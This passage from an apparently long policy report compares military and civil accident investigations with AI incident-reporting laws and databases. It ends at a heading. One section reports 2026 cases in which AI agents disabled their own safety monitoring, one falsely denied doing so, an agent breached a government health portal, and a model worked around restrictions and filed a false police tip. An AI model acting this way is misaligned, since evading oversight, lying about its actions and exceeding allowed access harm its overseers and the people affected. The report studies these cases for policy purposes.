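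Some crews in Kuwait would already have known what was in the warning. Riggs was embedded with the battalion that later shot down White, and saw false tracks on its screens weeks before the war. Once, a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" and the soldiers said they had nearly fired on a Navy F/A-18. One of the battalion's officers said he was sending daily reports about the false tracks to higher command. The Army's ground rules forbade Riggs to report any of this at the time. That restriction was defensible, because Iraq would have wanted to know about the false tracks.

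Pilots had a much better claim to the information than television viewers did. White's father told Riggs that his son's only warning was the news that a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado. The Army could have told the Navy and the Air Force through secure channels that Patriots were mistaking aircraft for missiles. It is unclear what pilots would have done differently beyond staying away from the batteries, which White was already trying to do. The crews' trust in the software, their narrow training and the identification failures probably contributed more to the two accidents than secrecy did.

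The Army corrected some of these faults. A U.S. Army (2004) statement lists changes to the Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. Hawley adds that commanders now supervise decisions to fire more closely, and that instructors use cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question what the computer tells them. But as of 2017 the Army had not lengthened the training much, and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes when events departed from the script.

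## How aviation learns from accidents, and what military aviation shares

People in the US Army knew about several of the Patriot's weaknesses long before 2003, but nobody was required to act on their warnings. Civil aviation tries to avoid this problem with independent investigators, public reports and regulators who can order repairs. Military aircraft are outside most of that system, though armed forces have copied parts of it.

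### The civil system

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation sets common rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes must investigate. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may send representatives, as may the operator's home country. The investigators must be independent of the regulator, because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. They should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if they can.

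Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole aim of an investigation and restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes. According to the British government's *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018), a safety recommendation must never create a presumption of blame or liability.

Investigators can only recommend changes, but a regulator can require them by issuing an airworthiness directive. *Appendix III to GM1 M.B.303(b)*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, defines a directive as a document that mandates work on an aircraft to restore an acceptable level of safety. Regulators keep registers of aircraft, so they can send the directive to every owner, including those who have never heard of the fault.

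Companies often seem to make repairs before anyone formally tells them to. The AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2024*, from Britain's civil accident investigators, lists 20 formal recommendations and 103 significant safety improvements. But publishing a fault does not always prevent another accident. In April 2026 a Diamond DA42 training aircraft crashed into a hangar in South Australia, killing the instructor and the pilot. The ATSB's *Safety Advisory Notice*, from Australia's investigators, reports that part of the nose landing gear had fractured, apparently from metal fatigue. It cites mandatory service bulletins from the manufacturer, including one from 2013.

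### NASA's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took it over in 1976 and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and hazards to it. NASA's analysts remove the names, warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and put many of the reports in a public database.

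People who report get limited immunity. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by showing that they reported it to NASA within ten days, though the FAA can still record the violation. The FAA offers no immunity for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or to anyone it has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people are willing to report. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, however, so the total can't be used to measure how often things go wrong. Flying is very safe. In 2024 the airlines' trade association, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, about one in 5.8 million. Much of this safety is probably due to better engines, navigation equipment and simulators, so the accident rate is only weak evidence for the value of reporting.

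### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even this system can miss a fault until it has caused two fatal crashes. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

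Lion Air had a near miss the night before its crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault on a flight from Bali. The crew saved it by switching off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail. In the maintenance log they listed some of the warnings, but not the movements of the tail or how they had stopped them, so the mechanics and the next crew lacked the most important information.

Boeing had also withheld information, leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's agreement. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked. Boeing's motive was to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots moving from older 737s, not to protect military secrets.

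The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash. It told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, but did not mention MCAS. FAA analysts then estimated that without a permanent repair the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The public learned of the estimate only when a House committee released it in December 2019.

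After the second crash, China grounded its MAX aircraft within a day, and European regulators followed. The FAA did not follow until 13 March, when satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two crashes had a common cause. By then, nearly 400 aircraft were grounded worldwide, and American airlines could not fly theirs with passengers again for about 20 months.

Openness probably helped prevent a third crash, though it did not prevent the second. Regulators abroad could see that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed in similar ways, and they could stop flights without waiting for the FAA. A secret military system usually has no second regulator. If the office that bought the system wants to keep using it, few outsiders know enough to object.

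### The two military investigations

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes "state aircraft", which include those in military, customs and police service. Annex 13 therefore does not oblige a government to investigate a military crash independently or to publish what it finds.

The American armed forces usually investigate a serious crash twice. In the Air Force, a safety board first tries to find the cause quickly to prevent similar crashes. Its witnesses can speak under safety privilege, a legal promise that nobody will use their statements to the board for punishment or lawsuits. The privilege also covers the board's analysis and recommendations. A separate accident board then prepares a report that the Air Force can release to families, courts and the public. This second board can use factual evidence from the first, such as flight data, but has to interview the witnesses again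 without the promise. The other services have similar arrangements.

In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release statements made in confidence to its safety investigators. Unlike the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds*, safety privilege can protect a statement that contains no military secret. For example, a mechanic's admission that he skipped an inspection would not help an enemy, but he might not make it to someone who could end his career.

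Because of this confidentiality, the public report may be less frank than the private one, and relatives can reasonably suspect that the armed forces are hiding something. But the promise concerns what a witness said and how others may use it, so it gives no reason to keep the lesson from other crews. A safety board can warn every squadron that a part is failing without revealing who neglected it. Pilots' distrust of the FAA's original programme suggests that confidentiality for witnesses can increase reporting, but other users cannot learn from what witnesses report if it is kept secret from them.

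### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, is a good test of sharing because the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy all fly versions of it. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reports that four fatal accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members. According to Moldafsky's testimony to Congress on GAO's findings, *Osprey Aircraft* (2026), the Marine Corps averaged 8.58 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 and 13.93 in the next two years, while the Air Force's rate rose from 50.58 to 88.74.

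Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, objects that the Osprey's long-run record is near the middle for American military aircraft. He blames rising accident rates across several fleets on too few resources, weaker training and overworked maintenance crews. The Air Force has only about 50 Ospreys, so a few accidents can change their accident rate a lot. Even if Laird is right, GAO's findings about sharing are still worrying.

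The worst of these accidents killed eight people off Japan in November 2023. The investigation found that the Osprey's programme office had not passed on what earlier studies had found about risks in the proprotor gearbox, which transmits the engine's power to the rotors. Moldafsky explains that this limited the services' opportunities to change their guidance and training. The services also held no joint conference on the aircraft and its emergency procedures between 2020 and May 2025. A Marine officer told GAO that crews relied on "underground" information, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025).

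Sharing information would not have fixed the faults. As of June 2025 the programme had 28 unresolved risks specific to the Osprey, with a median age of about nine years. Officials attributed the delays to difficult engineering, changing funding priorities, the difficulty of taking aircraft out of service for repairs, and poor communication between the programme office and the units.

In its published findings, GAO does not attribute any of this to classification. The information about the gearbox did not reach crews who flew the aircraft, though they could presumably have been given it. GAO recommended a review of the agreements under which the services share safety information, so formal restrictions may have played some part, but the simpler explanation is that nobody had a clear duty to pass the information on. The Navy's own review produced 32 recommendations, according to NAVAIR (2025),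 the command that manages naval aircraft. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's five recommendations, all of which were still open in July 2026.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Because the crash involved an airliner, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent civilian agency, investigated the Army's part as well as the FAA's. Its 378-page final report, published in February 2026, made 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to AvBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*. In March 2025 the board had already urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route while aircraft were using the runway that the jet had been approaching.

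The helicopter route and the approach path could be only 75 feet apart vertically. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

The FAA held this information, and it was not secret. But collecting reports is of little use unless someone is assigned to look for patterns in them. According to AVweb, the NTSB's probable cause included the FAA's "failure to regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data". If analysts had compared the data with the route map, they could have seen the danger without any new reports from pilots.

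NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames weak safety oversight and risk management at both the FAA and the Army. One problem was that Black Hawk altimeters, which work by air pressure, could show a height well below the true one. The helicopter was above the route's 200-foot limit when it hit the jet, and its crew may not have realised. Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* reports that the board's hearing covered what the Army had told its aviators about these altimeter errors.

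Secrecy did affect one piece of equipment, ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position. Aircraft with ADS-B In can display these broadcasts. FAA rules let the armed forces switch off ADS-B Out on sensitive missions, because anyone with a cheap receiver could otherwise follow a helicopter carrying senior officials. The NTSB found that the Black Hawk was not broadcasting, although it was only on a training flight. Broadcasting might not have prevented the collision, since the jet had no ADS-B In and controllers could already see the helicopter on radar. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the board wants aircraft to use both ADS-B Out and ADS-B In.

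### The Watchkeeper crashes

Watchkeeper was a British Army surveillance drone that took off and landed automatically. Thales, a French company, supplied 54 of them, and five crashed between 2014 and 2018. Britain published very detailed inquiries into most of these crashes, so readers can check whether the same fault came back.

| Aircraft | Date of crash | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| WK031 | 16 October 2014 | The computer registered a landing in mid-air after a gust |
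| WK006 | 2 November 2015 | The computer registered a landing in mid-air in fog |
| WK042 | 3 February 2017 | The airspeed probes had no drain holes, and the computer rejected their readings |
| WK043 | 24 March 2017 | Control switched to a backup computer that was still in standby |
| WK050 | 13 June 2018 | The computer did not register a real landing |

In a normal landing, the computer starts checking for touchdown when the laser altimeters show that the drone is one metre above the runway. It then infers from the drone's movements that the wheels have hit the ground, and moves the tail to press the nose wheel down. If the computer moves the tail this way in the air, the drone dives. In the first crash, FlightGlobal reports, the crew did not know anything was wrong until they heard a "crash" call over the radio.

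*Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (Defence Safety Authority, 2016) reconstructs the second crash from the drone's data. Cloud reflected the laser altimeters' beams, so they read less than a metre when the drone was 362 feet up, and the computer began checking for a touchdown. The drone then pitched down to join its approach path, and the computer registered this movement as a landing. On two earlier attempts, the drone had automatically abandoned the approach after similar errors. For the third, the crew selected a "master override" that stopped it from doing so. The drone flew on for about a minute while the computer recorded it as being on the ground. At 23 feet the computer moved the tail, and the drone hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees.

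Investigators of the first crash had issued safety advice about the software in February 2015, almost nine months earlier. The Ministry of Defence's project team treated it as a capability issue rather than a safety one, reasoning that any crash would probably happen on the runway and hurt no one, and that the same weather was unlikely to recur. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) called this "an unusual judgement". Thales suggested several changes, including a physical sensor on the wheels, but the work stalled because the project team was waiting for the inquiry to finish and Thales was waiting for instructions from the project team.

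Since 2013, Thales had also limited its own flights in Wales when there was cloud at the start of the approach. It had not told the ministry's airworthiness authority or the Army's operators, whose technical manual called Watchkeeper an all-weather aircraft. The inquiry found that commercial ownership made the software harder to study too. Its panel could read the detailed specification, which belonged to the Israeli company Elbit, only while supervised by Thales and a joint venture between the two companies. The panel thought it had seen enough to explain the crash, but it never understood the software well enough to say whether other conditions could cause a false landing.

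The report on the first crash, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), came out on 12 August 2016, nine months after the second crash, so its publication could not have prevented that recurrence. The people who received the private warning got it in time but did not make the repair.

None of the three later crashes involved a computer registering a landing in mid-air, and engineers kept working on the problem. The test plan for WK042's last flight included the landing logic (Defence Safety Authority, 2019). But WK050 crashed because of the opposite error. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* reports that the drone touched down too far along the runway and the computer did not register the landing. The drone automatically took off again. The pilot cut the engine 12 metres up, and the drone glided over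 a road into a tree near a school.

A stricter test for touchdown would make false detections of landing rarer and missed landings more common. That may explain the WK050 crash, but the public accounts do not show whether engineers had changed the test beforehand. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report on WK050 after a freedom of information request. It removed some passages to protect relations with allies and a contractor's commercial interests, so readers cannot be sure they have the whole explanation.

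A different fault shows that a warning can also fail to reach the people who need it. Tests before WK043's last flight produced two fault codes that together meant the backup computer would not be ready to take over. Crews had seen the codes since 2013, and the drone had flown at least 11 times with both in the six weeks before it crashed. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) found that a maintenance procedure for the codes had existed since August 2013, but staff at the companies that flew and maintained the drone were surprised to hear of it. A separate technical note that would have helped them had never been published.

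### What carries over to AI

Armed forces could copy much of this system for AI without publishing secrets. They could let analysts report their own mistakes in confidence to an office with no power over their careers, and assign people who neither bought nor built the software to investigate failures. They could also keep a register of who uses each model, as regulators do for aircraft, so that warnings reach every user without anyone having to ask.

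Civil accident investigations would be too slow for AI. Aircraft designs change slowly, and regulators must approve the changes, so a report that takes a year still describes aircraft that people are flying. A supplier that updates its model every week will have released about 50 more versions by then, and an order to repair one version would soon be useless. A better order would describe the error and require every later version to pass a test for it, since an update can bring back an old fault as well as remove it. Quick warnings would be easier to adopt for AI. The FAA issued its directive only nine days after the Lion Air crash, though a fuller one might have saved more lives.

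AI failures may also leave no wreckage, but investigators can still work out the cause if somebody has kept good records. Searchers never found the main wreckage of WK043, and the inquiry worked out the likely cause from flight data and maintenance records. Noticing the failure at all is harder, because an AI system's wrong label for a lorry is much easier to overlook than a crashed drone.

The biggest difference is that an adversary may be trying to cause the failure. An enemy might use a published explanation of how a system fails, whereas explaining how fog affects an altimeter does not make fog more dangerous. Civil investigators have also dealt with hostile acts. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, the Dutch Safety Board published a detailed report and recommended better sharing of information about the risks of flying over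 conflict zones. Sharing that information makes passengers safer because airlines can avoid those areas, but an army has to keep using its software within reach of the enemy.

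## How civilian AI incidents are reported, and why military systems are exempt

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report the most serious failures to a public authority, much as airlines and manufacturers have had to for decades. The laws exclude most military use and cover fewer civilian failures than a reader might expect.

### The American state laws

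The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

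The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its responses), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

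A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York's law uses almost the same definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company cannot wait to finish its own investigation before reporting. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Pozza, Scott and White give its starting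 date as 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers the same developers as New York's law and sets the same 72-hour limit. It takes effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but its audits begin a year later, in 2028. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must then hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. After the audit, the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audits check whether a company follows its published safety rules. An auditor might find that the company has no good way of recording failures, but the audits do not investigate particular incidents.

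Except when a model deceives, all three laws require a report only after somebody has been hurt or a disaster has happened, so developers could leave most near misses unreported. The Lion Air crew that saved its aircraft the night before the fatal crash had the kind of information these laws mostly do not collect.

Other developers will learn little from the reports, because all three states exempt them from freedom of information requests. Officials will instead produce anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's officials may pass a report to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not require them to warn companies whose models may have the same fault. In California, only officials with a "specific need to know" may see companies' assessments of the risks of using their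 own models internally, a restriction much like the one on classified information.

### Military use under the state laws

The three laws use identical words to exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. If the Pentagon lawfully uses a model in an attack that kills 60 people, the developer does not have to report those deaths as a catastrophe.

This exclusion does not apply to loss of control of a model, which is a separate category. Read literally, the laws would still require a report if a model escaped control on a military network and a soldier was injured. Another clause exempts many such cases in California, because the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A Pentagon contract that forbids the developer to disclose incidents would therefore override the act. The act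 also yields to federal law, which makes it a crime to pass classified information to people who are not authorised to have it. New York and Illinois define a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation, so neither law would cover a model that the Pentagon trained itself.

The states had little choice about most of this exclusion, because federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution and the courts have long prevented states from regulating federal operations. The exclusion also makes sense for security, since a state emergency office holding reports on the weaknesses of military AI would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Congress could instead require the armed forces to report AI incidents to a cleared federal office.

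### The EU AI Act

The incident rule in the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers "high-risk AI systems placed on the Union market". These include AI that identifies people remotely by their faces, and AI safety components in some regulated products. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The deadline is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

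Under Article 73, the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hinder later efforts to find the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission. The American laws, by contrast, largely leave investigation and correction to the company.

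Article 73 has probably had almost no effect so far. It formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, hardly any company can have a high-risk system to report on. The official guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by August 2025, but the European Commission (2025) published only a draft, in September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the postponement.

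Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the 2026 changes did not suspend the obligations on general-purpose models. For now, Article 55 is the part of the act most likely to produce incident reports.

Article 2 of the act (reproduced with the latest amendments by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026) explicitly excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. The act therefore does not cover a program that only proposes targets. If a system is sold to both hospitals and armies, the act covers its use in hospitals. If an army finds that the system misreads abbreviations, Article 73 does not oblige anyone to report the error, though the supplier might have to report the same error if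 it harmed a patient.

The EU AI Act excludes military systems because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The exclusion does not prevent a government from writing similar rules for its own armed forces.

### Databases built from press reports

Public databases collect many incidents that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database, which the Pentagon's 2023 toolkit linked to, filters and publishes submissions from the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that most of the database's top contributors came from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information engineers would need to prevent a recurrence. For example, journalists can usually find out that a drone crashed but seldom get its logs.

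The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on the press even more directly. Its software searches the web for news about AI failures and classifies what it finds. For example, the entry *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* combines the Altius crashes in Florida, the Navy's stalled drone boats, problems with drones in Ukraine and a fire caused by an anti-drone system into a single incident.

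The entry is based on 31 articles published between 26 November and 1 December 2025, months after the boats stalled in May. The software classified 23 of the articles as describing an incident, seven as describing only a hazard (something that might cause harm later) and one as background. Yahoo Finance and U.S. News & World Report appear to have carried the same Reuters story under the same headline, but the software classified one as a hazard and the other as an incident.

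A count of military incidents compiled from news reports depends heavily on leaks. If one sailor gives a newspaper a report on five failures, the monitor may record a single incident, and if nobody talks, it records none. The total could rise in a year when weapons became more reliable but more people spoke to reporters. Civilian counts have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a pedestrian hit by a driverless car can call a newspaper. The databases are useful for finding examples, such as the press accounts of the 2003 Patriot accidents, but researchers cannot use them to tell whether military AI fails more often than civilian AI.

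First-hand reports would be much better evidence. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with a channel for anonymous reports and links to a register of AI systems. Turri presented it at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, in May 2026. An Air Force contract helped fund the work, but the slides do not cover how the armed forces' failures would get into the repository.

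### The systems compared

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and identified seven choices that designers of any such system must make. The table applies them to AI. Its military column covers only what is publicly known about the United States, and internal rules may fill some of the gaps.

| Design choice | State laws | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Public databases | US military AI |
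|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly accountability | Accountability and correction | Learning | Learning, in the plan for an incident repository |
| Who reports to whom | Developers and the public, to a state agency | Providers, to national authorities | The public and web searches, to everyone | Personnel, to their commanders |
| Type of incident | Safety, and some security | Safety and rights | Safety, rights and security | No common public definition |
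| How far the risk has developed | Mostly actual harm | Actual harm | Harm, near misses and hazards | Serious accidents; unclear for near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory, with fines | Mandatory, with fines | Voluntary | Mandatory for serious accidents; unclear for AI errors |
| Anonymity | The state knows the company; summaries omit names | Authorities know the provider | Cases usually come from published articles | Safety privilege after accidents; unclear for AI errors |
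| What happens next | Official review and a yearly summary | Investigation and correction | Publication | Often unknown; classification can limit sharing |

According to Wei and Heim, few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest that each goal may need its own system. The state laws partly avoid the problem by fining companies for failing to report an incident, rather than for the incident itself. But California can also fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks, and an honest incident report might reveal such a violation.

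They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. A study they cite estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 percent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff contributed 7 percent of the reports in the FAA's database and added detail to another 7 percent filed by others. Having many kinds of reporters matters even more for military AI, because the state laws and the EU act place the duty to report on the developer, who may be the last to learn of it when a model fails on a classified network. Removing the military exclusions would achieve little unless the officers who use the model also had to report.

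### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

Much of what the public learned in 2026 about misbehaving AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) came from the companies that built them. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. A business that uses similar agents can check its own records for the same behaviour. But it cannot tell how common the behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and the 19 could be nearly all of them or a small sample.

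In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". An earlier warning would have let officials look for the weakness the agent had exploited and check whether anyone else had used it. Other governments can learn from the case that an intruder in their systems may be a company's agent rather than a criminal.

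The American state laws would probably not have sped up the warning. Minor effects are far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and any report would have gone to officials in California, who have no duty to tell Australia.

OpenAI also described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Other developers can use the cases to design tests, and the false denial gives them good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it did. California's law covers deception aimed at monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement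 first, and outsiders cannot use a public records request to see whether it filed a report.

On 9 October, Anthropic published a similar account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Other laboratories can take the same precaution immediately, without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

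In one of these cases, in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The delay may reflect slow detection more than a lack of candour.

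Both companies published accounts, which others can use, of failures that embarrassed them. But because publication is voluntary, a company can stop publishing or leave out the cases that would damage it most.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On the day Anthropic published its account, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

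The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models and that also reviewed Anthropic's risk report that month. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

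Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine safety concern. Either way, employees who read about the case may become more careful about what they tell outside evaluators. OpenAI needs some confidentiality rules because it has legitimate secrets, such as security weaknesses that a thief could use. Armed forces face the same difficulty when they punish people for disclosing classified information.

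California's law offers limited help in such a dispute. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, though other laws may protect some of those reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

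### The same failures on a classified network

If these failures had happened on a classified network, the public would probably have heard of them only through a leak, as with the Chinese ship. An agent there could not have reached the Medicare portal, but it might have broken into another agency's secret database. Its owners could have been told through cleared channels, perhaps sooner than Australia was, but unlike the Philadelphia police, they could not have complained to the press. A false tip in an intelligence database might also have been more dangerous than one in a police inbox, because analysts could have mistaken it for a genuine report.

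OpenAI found that some of its own agents had weakened their monitoring. If those agents had been on a classified network, the company would have had to ask the Pentagon for their records, which would have made the cases harder to study.

Secrecy would have had some benefits. An adversary who learns that routine instructions can lead an agent to weaken its monitoring may try to write such instructions. The companies accepted that risk when they published, but a commander whose agents handle war plans could reasonably decide not to accept it.

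The Pentagon can still use what the companies publish. OpenAI is one of the suppliers for the Pentagon's classified networks, so officials can read about the two monitoring cases and test their own agents for the same behaviour. If those tests find a worse version of the fault, civilian users of the same model will hear about it only if the Pentagon decides to tell them or OpenAI.

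## Whether secrecy makes faults last longer and spread further

If the Pentagon keeps quiet about a fault in a model that civilians also use, the civilians have to find it for themselves. People on two military programmes who are not allowed to talk to each other also have to find a shared fault separately. A small calculation shows how much delay this could cause, and older weapons and warning systems give some idea of whether it does in practice.

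### A simple model

Suppose a fault causes r failures a month across all users of the system. A share p of these failures produces a usable report, meaning one that reaches an engineer with enough detail to work on. The engineers need k such reports to find the cause and fix it. Usable reports arrive at rp a month, so the fix takes k/(rp) months on average, and users suffer k/p failures first.

If the users are split into m equal compartments that share neither reports nor fixes, each compartment has only r/m failures a month, so it takes m times as long to collect k reports. Each compartment still has k/p failures before its own fix, so the total number of failures is also m times as large.

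Secrecy can raise m by separating users. It can also lower p by discouraging reports or removing the details that engineers need. In the table, r is 2 failures a month and k is 3 reports.

| Share of failures reported (p) | Compartments (m) | Months to a fix | Failures before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 60 | 120 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published values of p or m for a real military system. But the two effects multiply. Poor reporting makes a fix take five times as long and the compartments make it take four times as long, so a three-month fix takes five years.

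If one report is enough (k = 1), the fix takes one month and 2 failures in the top row, and 20 months and 40 failures in the bottom row, so secrecy still multiplies both by 20. However, a failure dramatic enough to convince engineers by itself will probably be reported, so p should be close to 1, and news of it may well cross compartments too. With one compartment and every failure reported, the fix would take half a month and follow a single failure. Secrecy should therefore do the most damage when failures are small and ambiguous, and engineers have to compare several to see a pattern.

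The model leaves out the time between understanding a fault and repairing it. In 1991, the new software to fix the Patriot's clock took five days to write and ten to deliver. With the Watchkeeper drone and the V-22 Osprey, much of the delay came after somebody had reported the problem, so better reporting would not have shortened that part.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

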